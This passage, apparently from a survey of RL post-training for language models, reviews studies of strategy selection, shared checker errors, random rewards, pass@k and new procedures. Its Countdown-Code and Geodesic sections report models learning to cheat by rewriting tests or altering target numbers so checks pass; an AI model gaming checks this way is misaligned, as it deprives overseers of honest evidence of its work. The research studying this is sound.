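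Suppose the checker accepts 97 as an answer to 3 × 4 but not to any other prompt. The other 63 prompts all lower the probability of answering 97. Because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, this also makes 97 less likely as an answer to 3 × 4. If the checker accepts 97 for every prompt, every prompt raises the probability instead.

To test this explanation, the researchers gave each prompt its own copy of the network, with the same starting weights. The fraction of rewarded answers that were wrong then hardly depended on how many prompts shared the accepted error. Even when all the prompts shared it, that fraction fell by 0.090 and accuracy reached 96%. This is strong evidence that the shared parameters caused the difference.

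The rise to 0.160 is much less certain than the fall to 0.025. It is an average over ten runs that ended anywhere between 0.02 and 0.56, and the median, 0.11, was below the starting value. Whenever training converged, shared errors ended up more common than separate ones, but whether either kind rose above its starting level depended on the size of the update steps. With steps three times as large, the fraction for the shared error rose by 0.600 on average and rose in all ten runs, while separate errors still became rarer. With steps ten times as large, even the separate errors became more common, and accuracy in that condition fell to 28%. With GRPO and groups of eight, the fraction fell by 0.103 for separate errors and rose by 0.663 for the shared one.

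With a KL penalty of β = 0.3, the fraction for separate errors stayed at its starting value, as the filter formula predicts. The penalty lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%, because training without it would have removed most of the errors.

Li and colleagues also derived an approximate rule for when an accepted error grows. The rule uses the total probability that the model gives to the error across the prompts, weighted by how strongly those prompts influence each other. The error tends to grow if the fraction of this total on prompts where the error is accepted is higher than the model's overall pass rate. This closely resembles the condition r > J in the selection model, with the weighted fraction in place of the strategy's success rate. The rule covers only one of several channels of influence, and others were about as large, so a higher fraction favors growth, but the pass rate is not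 an exact threshold.

The objection therefore changes the selection model but doesn't overturn it. A shortcut that works on many problems can be reinforced by all of them, while one that works on only a few can be weakened by its failures on others. But the effective success rate depends on which problems the network treats as similar, and nobody can determine that from the training data. The experiment is also a limited model of shortcuts, because the accepted error was a single fixed string that the researchers had planted in earlier training. A shortcut like "always choose option A" is close to a fixed string, but a habit of reasoning would produce a different string on every problem.

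This result is useful for repairing checkers. In another experiment, the model had learned both kinds of error, and the researchers compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. Removing the error shared by all the prompts left the model at 99% accuracy, while removing errors that differed between prompts left it at 91%. With larger steps, the gap grew to 38 percentage points.

### When the right answer starts out rare

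In the selection model, a strategy with a share of zero never grows, and one with a tiny share takes a long time to grow. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this by rewarding models for producing a specific film quotation. They tested each model before and after fine-tuning it on the quotation.

| Model | Before RL | After RL | Before RL, with fine-tuning | After RL, with fine-tuning |
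| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.8% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 8.0% | 92.5% |

The selection model predicts this order, and the low results could partly reflect runs that were too short. Clay and colleagues describe the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B as a complete failure, but its probability of producing the quotation rose about twentyfold. With plain gradients, a strategy that starts at 0.48% needs about six times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 3.52%. Chance also affects the results when successes are this rare. In groups of eight, a model with a success rate of 0.48% produces at least one success in only about 4% of groups, compared with 25% for a model at 3.52%.

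The starting probability doesn't fully determine the outcome, however. On one problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 3.9%, slightly above Qwen2-7B's rate on the quotation, yet reached only 10.2%. When it also received partial credit for correct intermediate steps, it reached 92.2%. Partial credit lets training reinforce correct steps before the model completes a solution. A version first trained to avoid the right answer stayed at zero with either kind of reward, although it recovered some of the steps with partial credit.

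### How a few examples of cheating can spread

The same dynamics can help an unwanted strategy. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models a number puzzle split across two program files. One file had a gap for an arithmetic expression that had to equal a target number, and the other contained the test. A model could solve the puzzle, or cheat by changing the numbers or rewriting the test so that it always passed. Both approaches earned the reward because it depended on whether the test passed.

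Two of eight models learned to cheat when they went straight into reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 solutions by o4-mini, an OpenAI model, before reinforcement learning. All the solutions passed the test, but 1.2% did so by cheating. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, however, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80–90%. Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on the same examples but stayed near zero, so reinforcement learning doesn't always amplify a small initial share of cheating.

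Fine-tuning changes more than the amount of cheating, so comparing different mixtures gives better evidence. The researchers fine-tuned three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Models given more cheating examples cheated earlier in reinforcement learning. Llama-3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% with all three mixtures, as the selection model predicts if training continues for long enough. The two Qwen models still cheated less at the end of training with the 5% mixture than with the other two. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, cheated 19% of the time with the 5% mixture and roughly half the time with the others.

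Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the proportion of cheats matters, but comparing sets of equal size can't separate the proportion from the number, because the two rise together. One comparison suggests that the proportion matters more. Llama-3.2-3B cheated less than 20% of the time after training on the original set, which contained about 190 cheats, and about 80% of the time after training on the 5% mixture, which contained only 100. This is weak evidence, because the two runs also differed in other ways.

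The examples may also have influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen them, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number to one it could reach. The models also differ in size, but the contrast is what one would expect if reinforcement learning amplifies whichever shortcut is already available.

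### A better start can delay a shortcut

A third strategy can slow the growth of the most successful one for a while. Suppose that on intact problems the model uses the intended strategy in 30% of attempts, the shortcut in 5%, and a strategy that always fails in the other 65%. The mean reward is about 0.32. By the rule w(r − J), the intended strategy's score rises at 0.17 and the shortcut's at only 0.03, although the shortcut succeeds more often. The shortcut can overtake the intended strategy only later, when few failing attempts remain and its 5-point advantage in success rate starts to matter.

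Chen, Li and Zou proved a general version of this. If the model's initial accuracy is higher than the success rate of every strategy except the best, the best strategy takes over steadily. If the second-best strategy's success rate is higher than the initial accuracy, it can delay the best strategy for a very long time, especially when the best strategy starts out rare. This can't happen with only two strategies, because the initial accuracy is an average of their success rates and so is never below the lower one.

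In a post on the forum LessWrong, the research group Geodesic simulated a model with a faithful strategy that succeeds 80% of the time, a cheating strategy that always earns the reward, and a third that always fails. When all three strategies started out equally likely, the model learned to cheat. When cheating started out rare enough, the model first learned the faithful strategy and switched to cheating only when training ran much longer.

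Sampling made the outcome less predictable. When Geodesic estimated each update from a small number of attempts, runs from the same starting point ended with different strategies, depending on what the model happened to try first. Some starting points that were safe with exact gradients led to cheating in some sampled runs. A single training run may therefore be weak evidence of what a given starting mixture usually leads to.

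In a final simulation, two strategies earned the same reward on the training problems but behaved differently on other problems. Geodesic started three runs with different proportions of the two strategies. All three runs improved indistinguishably on the training problems, but only the run that started with more of the desirable strategy behaved well outside training.

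## Choosing among strategies the model already has

Selection changes how often a model uses each of its strategies, but not how well it carries them out. It can be a general shift, in which the model uses one strategy more often on every problem, or routing, in which the model uses the strategy that suits each kind of problem. The previous section's equations allow only a general shift because they give each strategy a single score. Routing requires the model's choice of strategy to depend on the problem, so the model must be able to tell from the prompt which kind of problem it has.

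### Arithmetic with renamed numbers

The clearest demonstration of routing comes from Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*. To control which strategies Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had before reinforcement learning, they gave it an unusual kind of arithmetic.

The arithmetic uses only the numbers 0 to 10 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 11, so 9 × 4 = 36 becomes 3. Division also works. For example, dividing by 4 is the same as multiplying by 3, because 4 × 3 = 12 becomes 1. This system is a finite field called GF(11). In each problem, the eleven numbers also have new names assigned in a random order, such as "e10" for 7, and the model has to translate these names first.

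In an evaluation problem, the model is given a starting number and a list of steps and must find the result. In an inversion problem, it is given the steps and the result and must find the starting number. The model can solve either kind by forward reasoning, which follows the steps in order, or by backward reasoning, which undoes them starting from the last.

Suppose someone adds 3 to an unknown number, then adds 1, and gets 3. Backward reasoning gives 3 − 1 = 2, then 2 − 3 = −1, which is 10 in this system. Forward reasoning requires writing the equation x + 3 + 1 = 3 and solving for x. On evaluation problems, forward reasoning needs only numbers, while backward reasoning needs an equation.

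The researchers fine-tuned three versions of the model on 2,048 worked solutions to problems with two to five steps, half of them evaluation problems and half inversion problems. They trained one version only on forward solutions and another only on backward ones. For the third, they picked one of the two strategies at random for each problem.

All three models scored about 80% on new problems of the same length. The forward-only model solved nearly all evaluation problems but only 60–65% of inversion problems, while the backward-only model solved nearly all inversion problems but only 55–60% of evaluation problems. The mixed model chose a strategy at random, so half the time it used the one that didn't suit the problem. Using either strategy more often on both types of problem would have left its score at about 80%, while routing each problem to the strategy that suited it could bring the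 score close to 100%.

### What happened on longer problems

The researchers then ran GRPO on 1,024 problems with six to nine steps, rewarding only the final answer. The mixed model reached 95% or more on new problems of that length in all three runs. The forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%. The table shows accuracy on these longer problems, including for models that did their reinforcement learning on short problems instead:

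| Model | Kind of problem | Before RL | After RL on short problems | After RL on long problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward only | evaluation | 97.1% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Forward only | inversion | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward only | evaluation | 11.9% | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Backward only | inversion | 38.9% | 25.6% | 96.0% |
| Mixed | evaluation | 64.3% | 91.5% | 97.1% |
| Mixed | inversion | 27.1% | 32.2% | 94.1% |

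A simple program sorted the mixed model's solutions by strategy. Within about 40 training steps, the model was using forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. The other two models had only one strategy each, and they made almost no progress on the kind of problem it didn't suit.

The researchers also changed the proportions of the training problems. When 90% were evaluation problems, about 90% of the model's solutions used forward reasoning, and its accuracy was still nearly perfect. The model still used backward reasoning on the remaining problems, so the high overall share of forward reasoning does not mean that reinforcement learning had made the model prefer it in general.

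The mixed model improved partly by choosing strategies better and partly because backward reasoning became far more reliable on long inversion problems. Before reinforcement learning, the single-strategy models solved 97.1% and 38.9% of the problems that suited them. Always choosing the right strategy at those success rates would give a score of 68%, so better selection alone cannot explain the mixed model's rise from 47% to 96%.

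The gain is hard to divide between better selection of strategies and better execution of them, because selection adds more once backward reasoning is reliable. If the mixed model had started by using each strategy equally often, with the single-strategy models' success rates, selection would account for about half of the gain when counted before the improvement in execution and about three quarters when counted after it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call selection the main driver, which is plausible but depends on the order in which the two are counted.

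The result also held in GF(13) and on problems with up to 15 steps, but it was less robust to larger updates. With a learning rate five times as high, the mixed model ended at 51–54% in three of four settings, about what a model with one strategy would score. This would be expected if training had pushed the mixed model into using the same strategy for everything.

### Selection without a spurious cue

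Forward and backward reasoning are both valid, and neither relies on an irrelevant cue. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can match strategies to problems, but not that it would remove a shortcut. If the irrelevant cue is uncorrelated with the answer and the intended strategy does better on every problem, the model only needs to use that strategy more often, without learning which problems it suits.

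Routing could preserve a shortcut. Suppose the cue is reliable on one recognisable kind of problem and useless on another. A model that follows the cue on the first kind and reasons on the second may earn more reward than one that always reasons. Its training score would be high, and the shortcut would show up only when the cue failed on the first kind.

The setup also made it unusually easy for reinforcement learning to select the better strategy, because fine-tuning had made both strategies common. The better strategy may be rare in ordinary pretraining data.

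### A rare strategy in the parity task

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation with a parity task. The input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their product. Some pretraining demonstrations are long and include the running products, while the rest are short and give only the answer. For the input −1, +1, −1, a long demonstration is "−1, −1, +1" and a short one is "+1".

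Each step of a long solution is a single multiplication, which a model learns quickly. The short answer depends on all the inputs at once, and researchers believe that the number of examples a network needs to learn it grows exponentially with d. The model therefore learns to write correct long solutions but only guesses when it writes a short one. If a fraction p of the demonstrations are long, it writes a long solution in a fraction p of its attempts. With p = 25%, it gets 25% of its attempts right by working the answer out and another 37.5% by guessing, or 62.5% in total.

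At a temperature of zero, the same model does no better than chance. Long solutions always begin with the first input, and half of the short guesses equal it, so 62.5% of all attempts begin with that number. Of those attempts, 60% end there. The most probable next token therefore ends the answer, and the model always gives a short guess. It would give long solutions only if their share, p, were greater than (1 − p)/2, which means p > 1/3.

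The study's theorem applies to a simplified model built from linear predictors. It has two parts, which in words are:

- After pretraining, the model writes long solutions about as often as they appear in the data. At a temperature of zero, it performs at chance if p is below 1/3 and perfectly if p is above 1/3.
- If p is below 1/3, reinforcement learning brings the model to perfect accuracy at a temperature of zero. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of (1 − p)/p, so the whole procedure is efficient unless long demonstrations are exponentially rare.

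The proof uses a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which the model samples solutions and then trains on the correct ones. All the long solutions pass but only half the short ones do, so the share of long solutions changes from p to

2p / (1 + p)

This doubles the odds of a long solution in every round. A 25% share becomes 40% after one round, 57% after two and 73% after three. A 1% share takes six rounds to pass 1/3.

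Tsilivis and colleagues found the same pattern in transformers with 50 inputs and p = 25%. With pretraining alone, accuracy at a temperature of zero was still about 50% after about ten million sequences. When they switched to GRPO after about five million, accuracy rose to 100% within a few iterations. The model could already compute parity before the switch, and did so in a quarter of its attempts when sampling at a temperature of 1. Someone who saw only the accuracy at a temperature of zero would wrongly conclude that reinforcement learning had taught the model to compute parity.

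When the researchers started reinforcement learning before the model had properly learned the long strategy, its solutions became longer but it sometimes still failed on new inputs. They saw similar dynamics in multiplication and in Llama 3.2 3B, which they fine-tuned on GSM8K with worked solutions for only 5% of the problems. Reinforcement learning quickly brought Llama to the accuracy of a model fine-tuned with worked solutions for every problem.

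The poor strategy here is guessing, which succeeds far less often than the good one. On intact data, a shortcut can succeed more often than the intended strategy, and the same process would then favour the shortcut.

### Convergence on one format

Initial success rates don't always predict which strategy comes to dominate. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models from scratch on mixtures of mathematical text and worked problems. The worked problems came from TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, which contain solutions in two styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2, which contains solutions in ordinary language. These formats are recognisable, so the researchers could track which collection each answer resembled during reinforcement learning on GSM8K. Most runs used PPO, another policy gradient algorithm.

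A model with 150 million parameters, pretrained on all three, switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format within one pass through the training problems. Its accuracy rose fastest during the switch. In most runs, the format that came to dominate was also the one with the highest accuracy after pretraining.

There were exceptions. One model had seen TinyGSM once and OpenMathInstruct1 four times. It began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but it converged on TinyGSM, which was more accurate. A second model had seen OpenMathInstruct1 eight times. Its initial shares were similar and TinyGSM was again more accurate, yet it converged on OpenMathInstruct1 and ended with lower accuracy than the first model. Neither the initial shares nor the initial accuracies explain why the two models converged on different formats. The extra pretraining must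 have changed something else, perhaps how easily updates could reinforce the OpenMathInstruct1 format.

The format a model converged on also depended on its size. With the same three collections, a model with a billion parameters converged on ordinary language, although at the start this was its rarest format and was less accurate than TinyGSM. It still ended up more accurate than the smaller model. Converging on ordinary language may therefore have been a good outcome, since a format that is less accurate at first can improve more during training.

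These models did not match the format to the problem. GSM8K contains only one broad kind of problem, so a single format may well have been best for nearly all of it. Convergence still lowered pass@64 slightly towards the end of training, while pass@1 improved. When the researchers made the KL penalty ten times as strong, the model still wrote some answers in ordinary language. Its pass@1 was about the same, and its pass@64 no longer fell.

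### Gains from random rewards

A model can shift between strategies even when the rewards contain no information about which answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Rewarding a particular wrong answer to each problem raised accuracy by 24.1 points.

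The model often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run it. Before reinforcement learning, 65% of its answers contained code. It got 61% of the answers with code right, but only 28% of those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 95%.

If the two success rates had stayed the same, this shift would have raised accuracy by only about 10 points, so the choice between code and ordinary language explains at most about half of the gain. This estimate is rough because problems differ in difficulty and the model did not choose its strategy at random. A more direct test was to make the untrained model begin every answer by announcing that it would use Python. This raised accuracy by 15 points without reinforcement learning. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

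### The clipping account

Shao and colleagues attribute the change under random rewards to clipping, GRPO's cap on how far an update can move a token's probability. Random rewards alone should produce no consistent change, because GRPO's advantages average out to zero. Training updates the model several times on each batch of answers. Once a token's probability has risen more than 20% above its value when the answer was sampled, a positive advantage can't push it any higher, but a negative one can still push it down. The reverse applies once the probability has fallen by more than 20%.

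A token that starts at 2% probability reaches the upper limit at 2.4%. For a token that starts at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, so it never applies. The lower limit, at 68%, still protects that token from large falls. On average, this favours whatever the model was already likely to write.

This account also suggests why random rewards did not reliably help two other model families, Llama and OLMo. Llama models wrote little or no code, so training had no such habit to strengthen. A fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B wrote code in 98% of its answers but got only 21% of those right, compared with 40% of its answers in ordinary language, so writing code even more often would not help.

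When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, some runs still improved, but the gain was no longer consistent. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of the tokens when they trained the same model. Their runs often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. They also saw gains in a Llama model that had learned from the solutions of a stronger reasoning model. These results are strong evidence that clipping is not the only cause of the gains.

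The paper's explanation is that random rewards do less damage to models that already answer most problems correctly. By its formula, however, the expected damage exactly cancels the useful signal that correct rewards would have provided. The explanation can account for why stronger models train more smoothly, but not why their accuracy rises on average.

### Memorized answers and the starting model

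Another possibility is that reinforcement learning selected memorized answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance, but random rewards gave no reliable gain. Wu, Zhang and colleagues also found that the usual chat format lowered Qwen's scores before reinforcement learning, so part of the apparent gain came from adapting to that format.

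Memorization can't explain every case. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used synthetic arithmetic problems to compare two versions of OLMo-2-7B. One came from the end of pretraining and the other from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more mathematics and other selected data. The researchers trained both versions on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, and repeated this 16 times. When the earlier version had written the answers, its accuracy rose by an average of 0.6 points and never ended above 9.5%, while the later version gained 4.5 points on average and went from 13.5% to 80% in its best run.

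Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the models. The large gap between the average and best runs also suggests that random rewards change a model unpredictably and occasionally make a useful ability much easier to use.

*Olmo 3* (2025) found no improvement from random rewards and took this as evidence that the model's pretraining data did not contain the test problems. But a model can also fail to improve because it has no suitable strategy for the rewards to strengthen, so this test can't rule out contamination on its own.

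## Carrying out a strategy better and building a new one

Once a model always uses its best strategy, any further gain has to come from higher execution reliability or from a new method.

A new method here means a procedure that the starting model practically never produces. No procedure is strictly absent, because a language model gives every possible text a probability above zero. But a procedure that turns up once in ten million attempts will probably not appear in a thousand, so the claim that a model lacks a procedure makes sense only for a stated number of attempts.

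### What coverage can show

Better execution of an existing strategy can raise coverage as well as pass@1, so a rise in coverage alone does not show that a model has learned a new procedure. Suppose a problem takes 40 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. Its chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts is under 1%. If training raises the accuracy per step to 95%, that chance rises above 99.9%, even though the model still follows the same method.

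A new procedure can also leave coverage unchanged, for instance if it only speeds up solving problems that the model could already solve. Researchers have to examine a model's steps to find out how it solves problems.

### Steadier answers on MATH-500

Qin and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on the MATH training problems, and tested them on MATH-500. Before training, the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model depended heavily on the sampling temperature. After training, it was nearly the same at every temperature they tried. They call this temperature distillation.

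A small calculation shows how it can arise. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the model gives the right next token a probability of 80% and a wrong one 20%. The right token's probability is then 94% at a temperature of 0.5 and 76% at 1.2. If training raises the 80% to 99%, these probabilities rise to 99.99% and 98%. The model is then more consistent at a temperature of 1.2 than it was at 0.5 before training.

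The gains were largest on problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter model had already solved about half the time. In a sample of the training problems, those with an initial success rate of about 40% improved most, by 45 percentage points. On the test problems, the largest gain was about 35 points, at an initial success rate of about 60%. This fits GRPO, whose updates are largest when half the attempts succeed, and problems the model nearly always solves leave little room for improvement. At a success rate of 60%, a majority vote over many answers would already have picked the right one, so part of the benefit on new problems was available without training.

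Performance on the hardest problems barely changed. Training enabled the model to solve two problems in the training sample that it couldn't solve before, and none in the test set. Qin and colleagues call this limit a coverage wall and found the same pattern with other model sizes, other benchmarks and one other model family.

### Planning and execution

To find out what had improved, Qin and colleagues assessed planning (choosing the right sequence of steps) separately from execution (carrying the steps out correctly). They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to summarize the main steps of each reference solution, then to judge whether the tested model's solution attempted those steps and, if so, whether it carried them out without serious errors.

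Even the smallest model had a valid plan for most problems. Execution was much worse and improved steeply with model size. GRPO improved execution at all three sizes and had a smaller effect on planning.

The published examples suggest that the grades are noisy, although Qin and colleagues checked some by hand and found that they agreed closely with human judgment. Three of the five solutions they print as examples of failed execution reached the right final answer. In one example of failed planning, the solution took much the same approach as the reference but used a wrong formula for the distance from a point to a plane, which could equally be called an execution error. Noise of this kind makes it harder to separate planning from execution. It would explain the improvement in execution only if the grader was also more lenient with solutions written after training, perhaps because they were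 tidier.

Another experiment supports the idea that GRPO made the model generally more careful. Qin and colleagues trained seven copies of the model, each on one subject, such as geometry or algebra. The gains were about the same whichever subject a copy had trained on. If the copies had learned new mathematics, each should have improved most on its own subject.

### Did training repair the sensitivity to cues?

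Qin and colleagues suggest that temperature distillation makes solutions less sensitive to irrelevant cues, such as whether the model has written "unit" or "block". To test this, they had GPT-4.1-mini label the errors in the solutions whose execution failed. After GRPO there were far fewer elementary mistakes, such as giving a triangle six sides, and far fewer basic logic errors, but the number of errors about high-school facts hardly fell.

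This is evidence that training removed some kinds of error, but it is little evidence about cues. A model can give a triangle six sides without a cue prompting it, and a sharper probability distribution would make such errors rarer whatever caused them. The labels are also imperfect. In one printed example, the grader marks a step in modular arithmetic incorrect, then derives the same step in the next sentence and marks it correct.

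This study includes no experiment that changes a cue and measures the effect. One could stop a solution just before the word in question, force the model to write either "unit" or "block", and compare the accuracy of the resulting solutions, both before and after GRPO. If the accuracy gap between the two words were smaller after GRPO, the model would have become less sensitive to the wording.

Without such a test, selection could also explain the improvement. Suppose a model uses two wordings equally often, and one leads to the right answer 70% of the time and the other 30%. Its accuracy is 50%. If training leads it to use the better wording 90% of the time, its accuracy rises to 66%, although it is as sensitive to the wording as before.

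### When the base model gets more attempts

The coverage wall was part of a wider finding that year. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with RLVR with their base models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one collection of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved a share of problems about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

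To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. The pattern was the same on programming problems, where guessing is nearly impossible because an answer has to pass a set of tests.

They concluded that the abilities of a model trained with RLVR come from its base model and are limited by it. On the AIME 2024 competition, a trained model could solve almost no problems that its base model could not. Six different RLVR algorithms gave similar results. A distilled model, meaning one trained on solutions written by a stronger model, did better than the base model at every number of attempts.

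Yue and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens in a text. For two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own most typical answers. This shows that the base model rated the tokens as likely in context, but not that it would produce the whole answers in practice. A 1,000-token text with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁹. Texts the base model writes itself can be just as improbable, so such a low probability doesn't show that it couldn't have produced an answer either. A new procedure made of familiar steps could also have a low perplexity.

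### How far the reversal holds up

The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the curves suggested. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, required a trained model to be significantly ahead of its base model at some number of attempts and significantly behind at a larger one. Of nine public models tested with ordinary limits on answer length, only one met this standard, narrowly, and it no longer did after a correction for the number of models tested. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine, and all four fell visibly behind their base models, but mostly by too little to rule out chance.

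The limit on answer length can create or hide a reversal, because base models tend to write longer answers and an answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out in 31% of its answers and its trained version in 12%, and the trained version stayed ahead throughout. With about 32,000 tokens, the base model clearly overtook it.

Yang then used the longer limit on 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with the study's other problem sets. Two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters gained 8 and 11 points with one attempt but lost about 2 points with 128 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss. A null result here can be weak evidence, because some of these tests had only about a 20% chance of detecting a loss of the size the data suggested.

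The losses came from a few problems. Before training, one model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them in 105 attempts and never solved the other. Accuracy on hard problems rose on average, but on 2–3% of the problems that the base model could sometimes solve, the trained model settled on a single wrong answer, often the base model's most common answer. Even when given up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, the trained model still failed on most of these problems.

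When k is large, only rarely solved problems still affect pass@k, so a few lost problems matter. A problem with a 1% success rate has a 92% chance of being solved at least once in 256 attempts, while one with a 0.01% success rate has a 2.5% chance. Liu proved more generally that the base model must overtake the trained model at large enough k if training lowers the success rate on enough of the hardest problems, but need not otherwise.

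Researchers still disagree about whether ordinary RLVR can add new solutions to a model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that, without outside help with exploration, RLVR can only strengthen, preserve or destroy correct solutions that the base model already contains. On this account, a model can contain both a right and a wrong approach to the same problem, and training on a small sample of attempts sometimes commits it to the wrong one.

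*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports the opposite. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, although a growing number of others stopped being solvable. Part of that gain may be chance, because a problem with a success rate of 0.1% has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Giving the base model another 256 attempts would show how many of the problems it had failed can be solved without any training.

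### A grammar in which every step can be checked

Pass@k can't settle this disagreement because it doesn't show how the model reached its answers. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore built a task in which a program can check every step. The task uses an alphabet of 20 letters, and each letter has up to three strings that can replace it. For example, "a" can become "qs", "q" can become "nd" and "s" can become "iq". No two letters share a string, so each replacement can be undone in only one way.

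They pretrained a small transformer on random chains of single replacements and reversals. In reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to the letter it came from. With the rules above, it can reduce "ndiq" to "qiq", then to "qs", then to "a".

The model can also combine steps. Going from "qiq" straight to "a" merges two steps that depend on each other, and going from "ndiq" to "qs" does two independent steps at once. Neither kind of combined step appears in the pretraining data. A rewrite that no sequence of rules can produce, such as "nd" to "s", is invalid.

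The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so a model could earn it with invalid rewrites as long as the final letter was correct. Abdulsalam and colleagues describe the prompt inconsistently, in one place as the string alone and in another as the string and the target letter. If the prompt included the target letter, it would have been especially easy to earn the reward this way.

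Answers could be at most 256 tokens long. At the lowest of five difficulty levels, a solution written one step at a time just fit. Each level after that needed one more step, so the model had to combine steps to finish within the limit. Training used only the three lowest levels.

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 10 of 16 test problems at the lowest level, 3 of 16 at the next and 1 of 16 at the third. It solved none of the 32 problems at the two highest levels. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts.

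At first the model only got better at single steps. Steps that merged dependent reductions became more common after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500. By the end, the model had used most of these merged steps before, so its success did not depend on finding a new one by chance each time.

In this task, "hard" problems follow the same rules as easy ones but are too long to write out within the token limit. With a larger limit, the pretrained model might have solved some of them one step at a time. Reinforcement learning added a shorter procedure, made from steps the model already knew.

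### Invalid rewrites under two kinds of training

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which uses only the successful answers. Both methods used the same problems and reward. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving, especially on hard problems.

Both GRPO and rejection fine-tuning produced many steps that were absent from the pretraining data, so trying more unusual steps does not explain GRPO's better results. Under rejection fine-tuning, a large part of the new steps were invalid throughout training. Under GRPO, invalid rewrites stayed rare, and a growing proportion of the new steps were valid. This is probably because GRPO also learns from failures, so it suppresses steps that are more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

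This is encouraging for removing shortcuts, but the conditions were favourable because an invalid rewrite usually led to the wrong letter and so appeared mostly in failed answers. An invalid step based on a cue that reliably gave the right answer would be more common among successful answers, and GRPO would then reinforce it.

### New procedures from rare steps

GRPO can reinforce a step only after the model has produced it at least once, so it selected each of the combined steps from what the model already produced. Complete solutions, however, can go from practically absent to common. If a problem needs three combined steps and the model produces each with a probability of 1%, it produces all three in one attempt in a million. If training on easier problems, which need only one such step, raises each probability to 90%, the model succeeds 73% of the time.

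Much of the disagreement between Yue and colleagues and their critics depends on whether one counts steps or whole solutions. One can say that the base model already contained all of the steps but none of the whole solutions.

Whether the model learned to combine reductions depended on its pretraining data. The researchers varied how often reductions followed one another in that data, and when consecutive reductions were rare, the model never reliably learned to combine them. A control model that saw about as many reductions as a more successful one, but fewer in a row, also did poorly. The model therefore needed practice in applying several rules in sequence, as well as knowledge of each rule.

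### The same test with Qwen3-4B

A small model trained on meaningless letters might memorize useful strings. To check this, Abdulsalam and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, simplify logical circuits. They replaced the names of the logical operations with unfamiliar tokens and fine-tuned the model to remove one operation at a time. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding only the final answer, with a limit of 128 tokens.

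The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the limit, but rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with up to 16 attempts per circuit. All of these solutions contained at least one valid combined step and no invalid steps.

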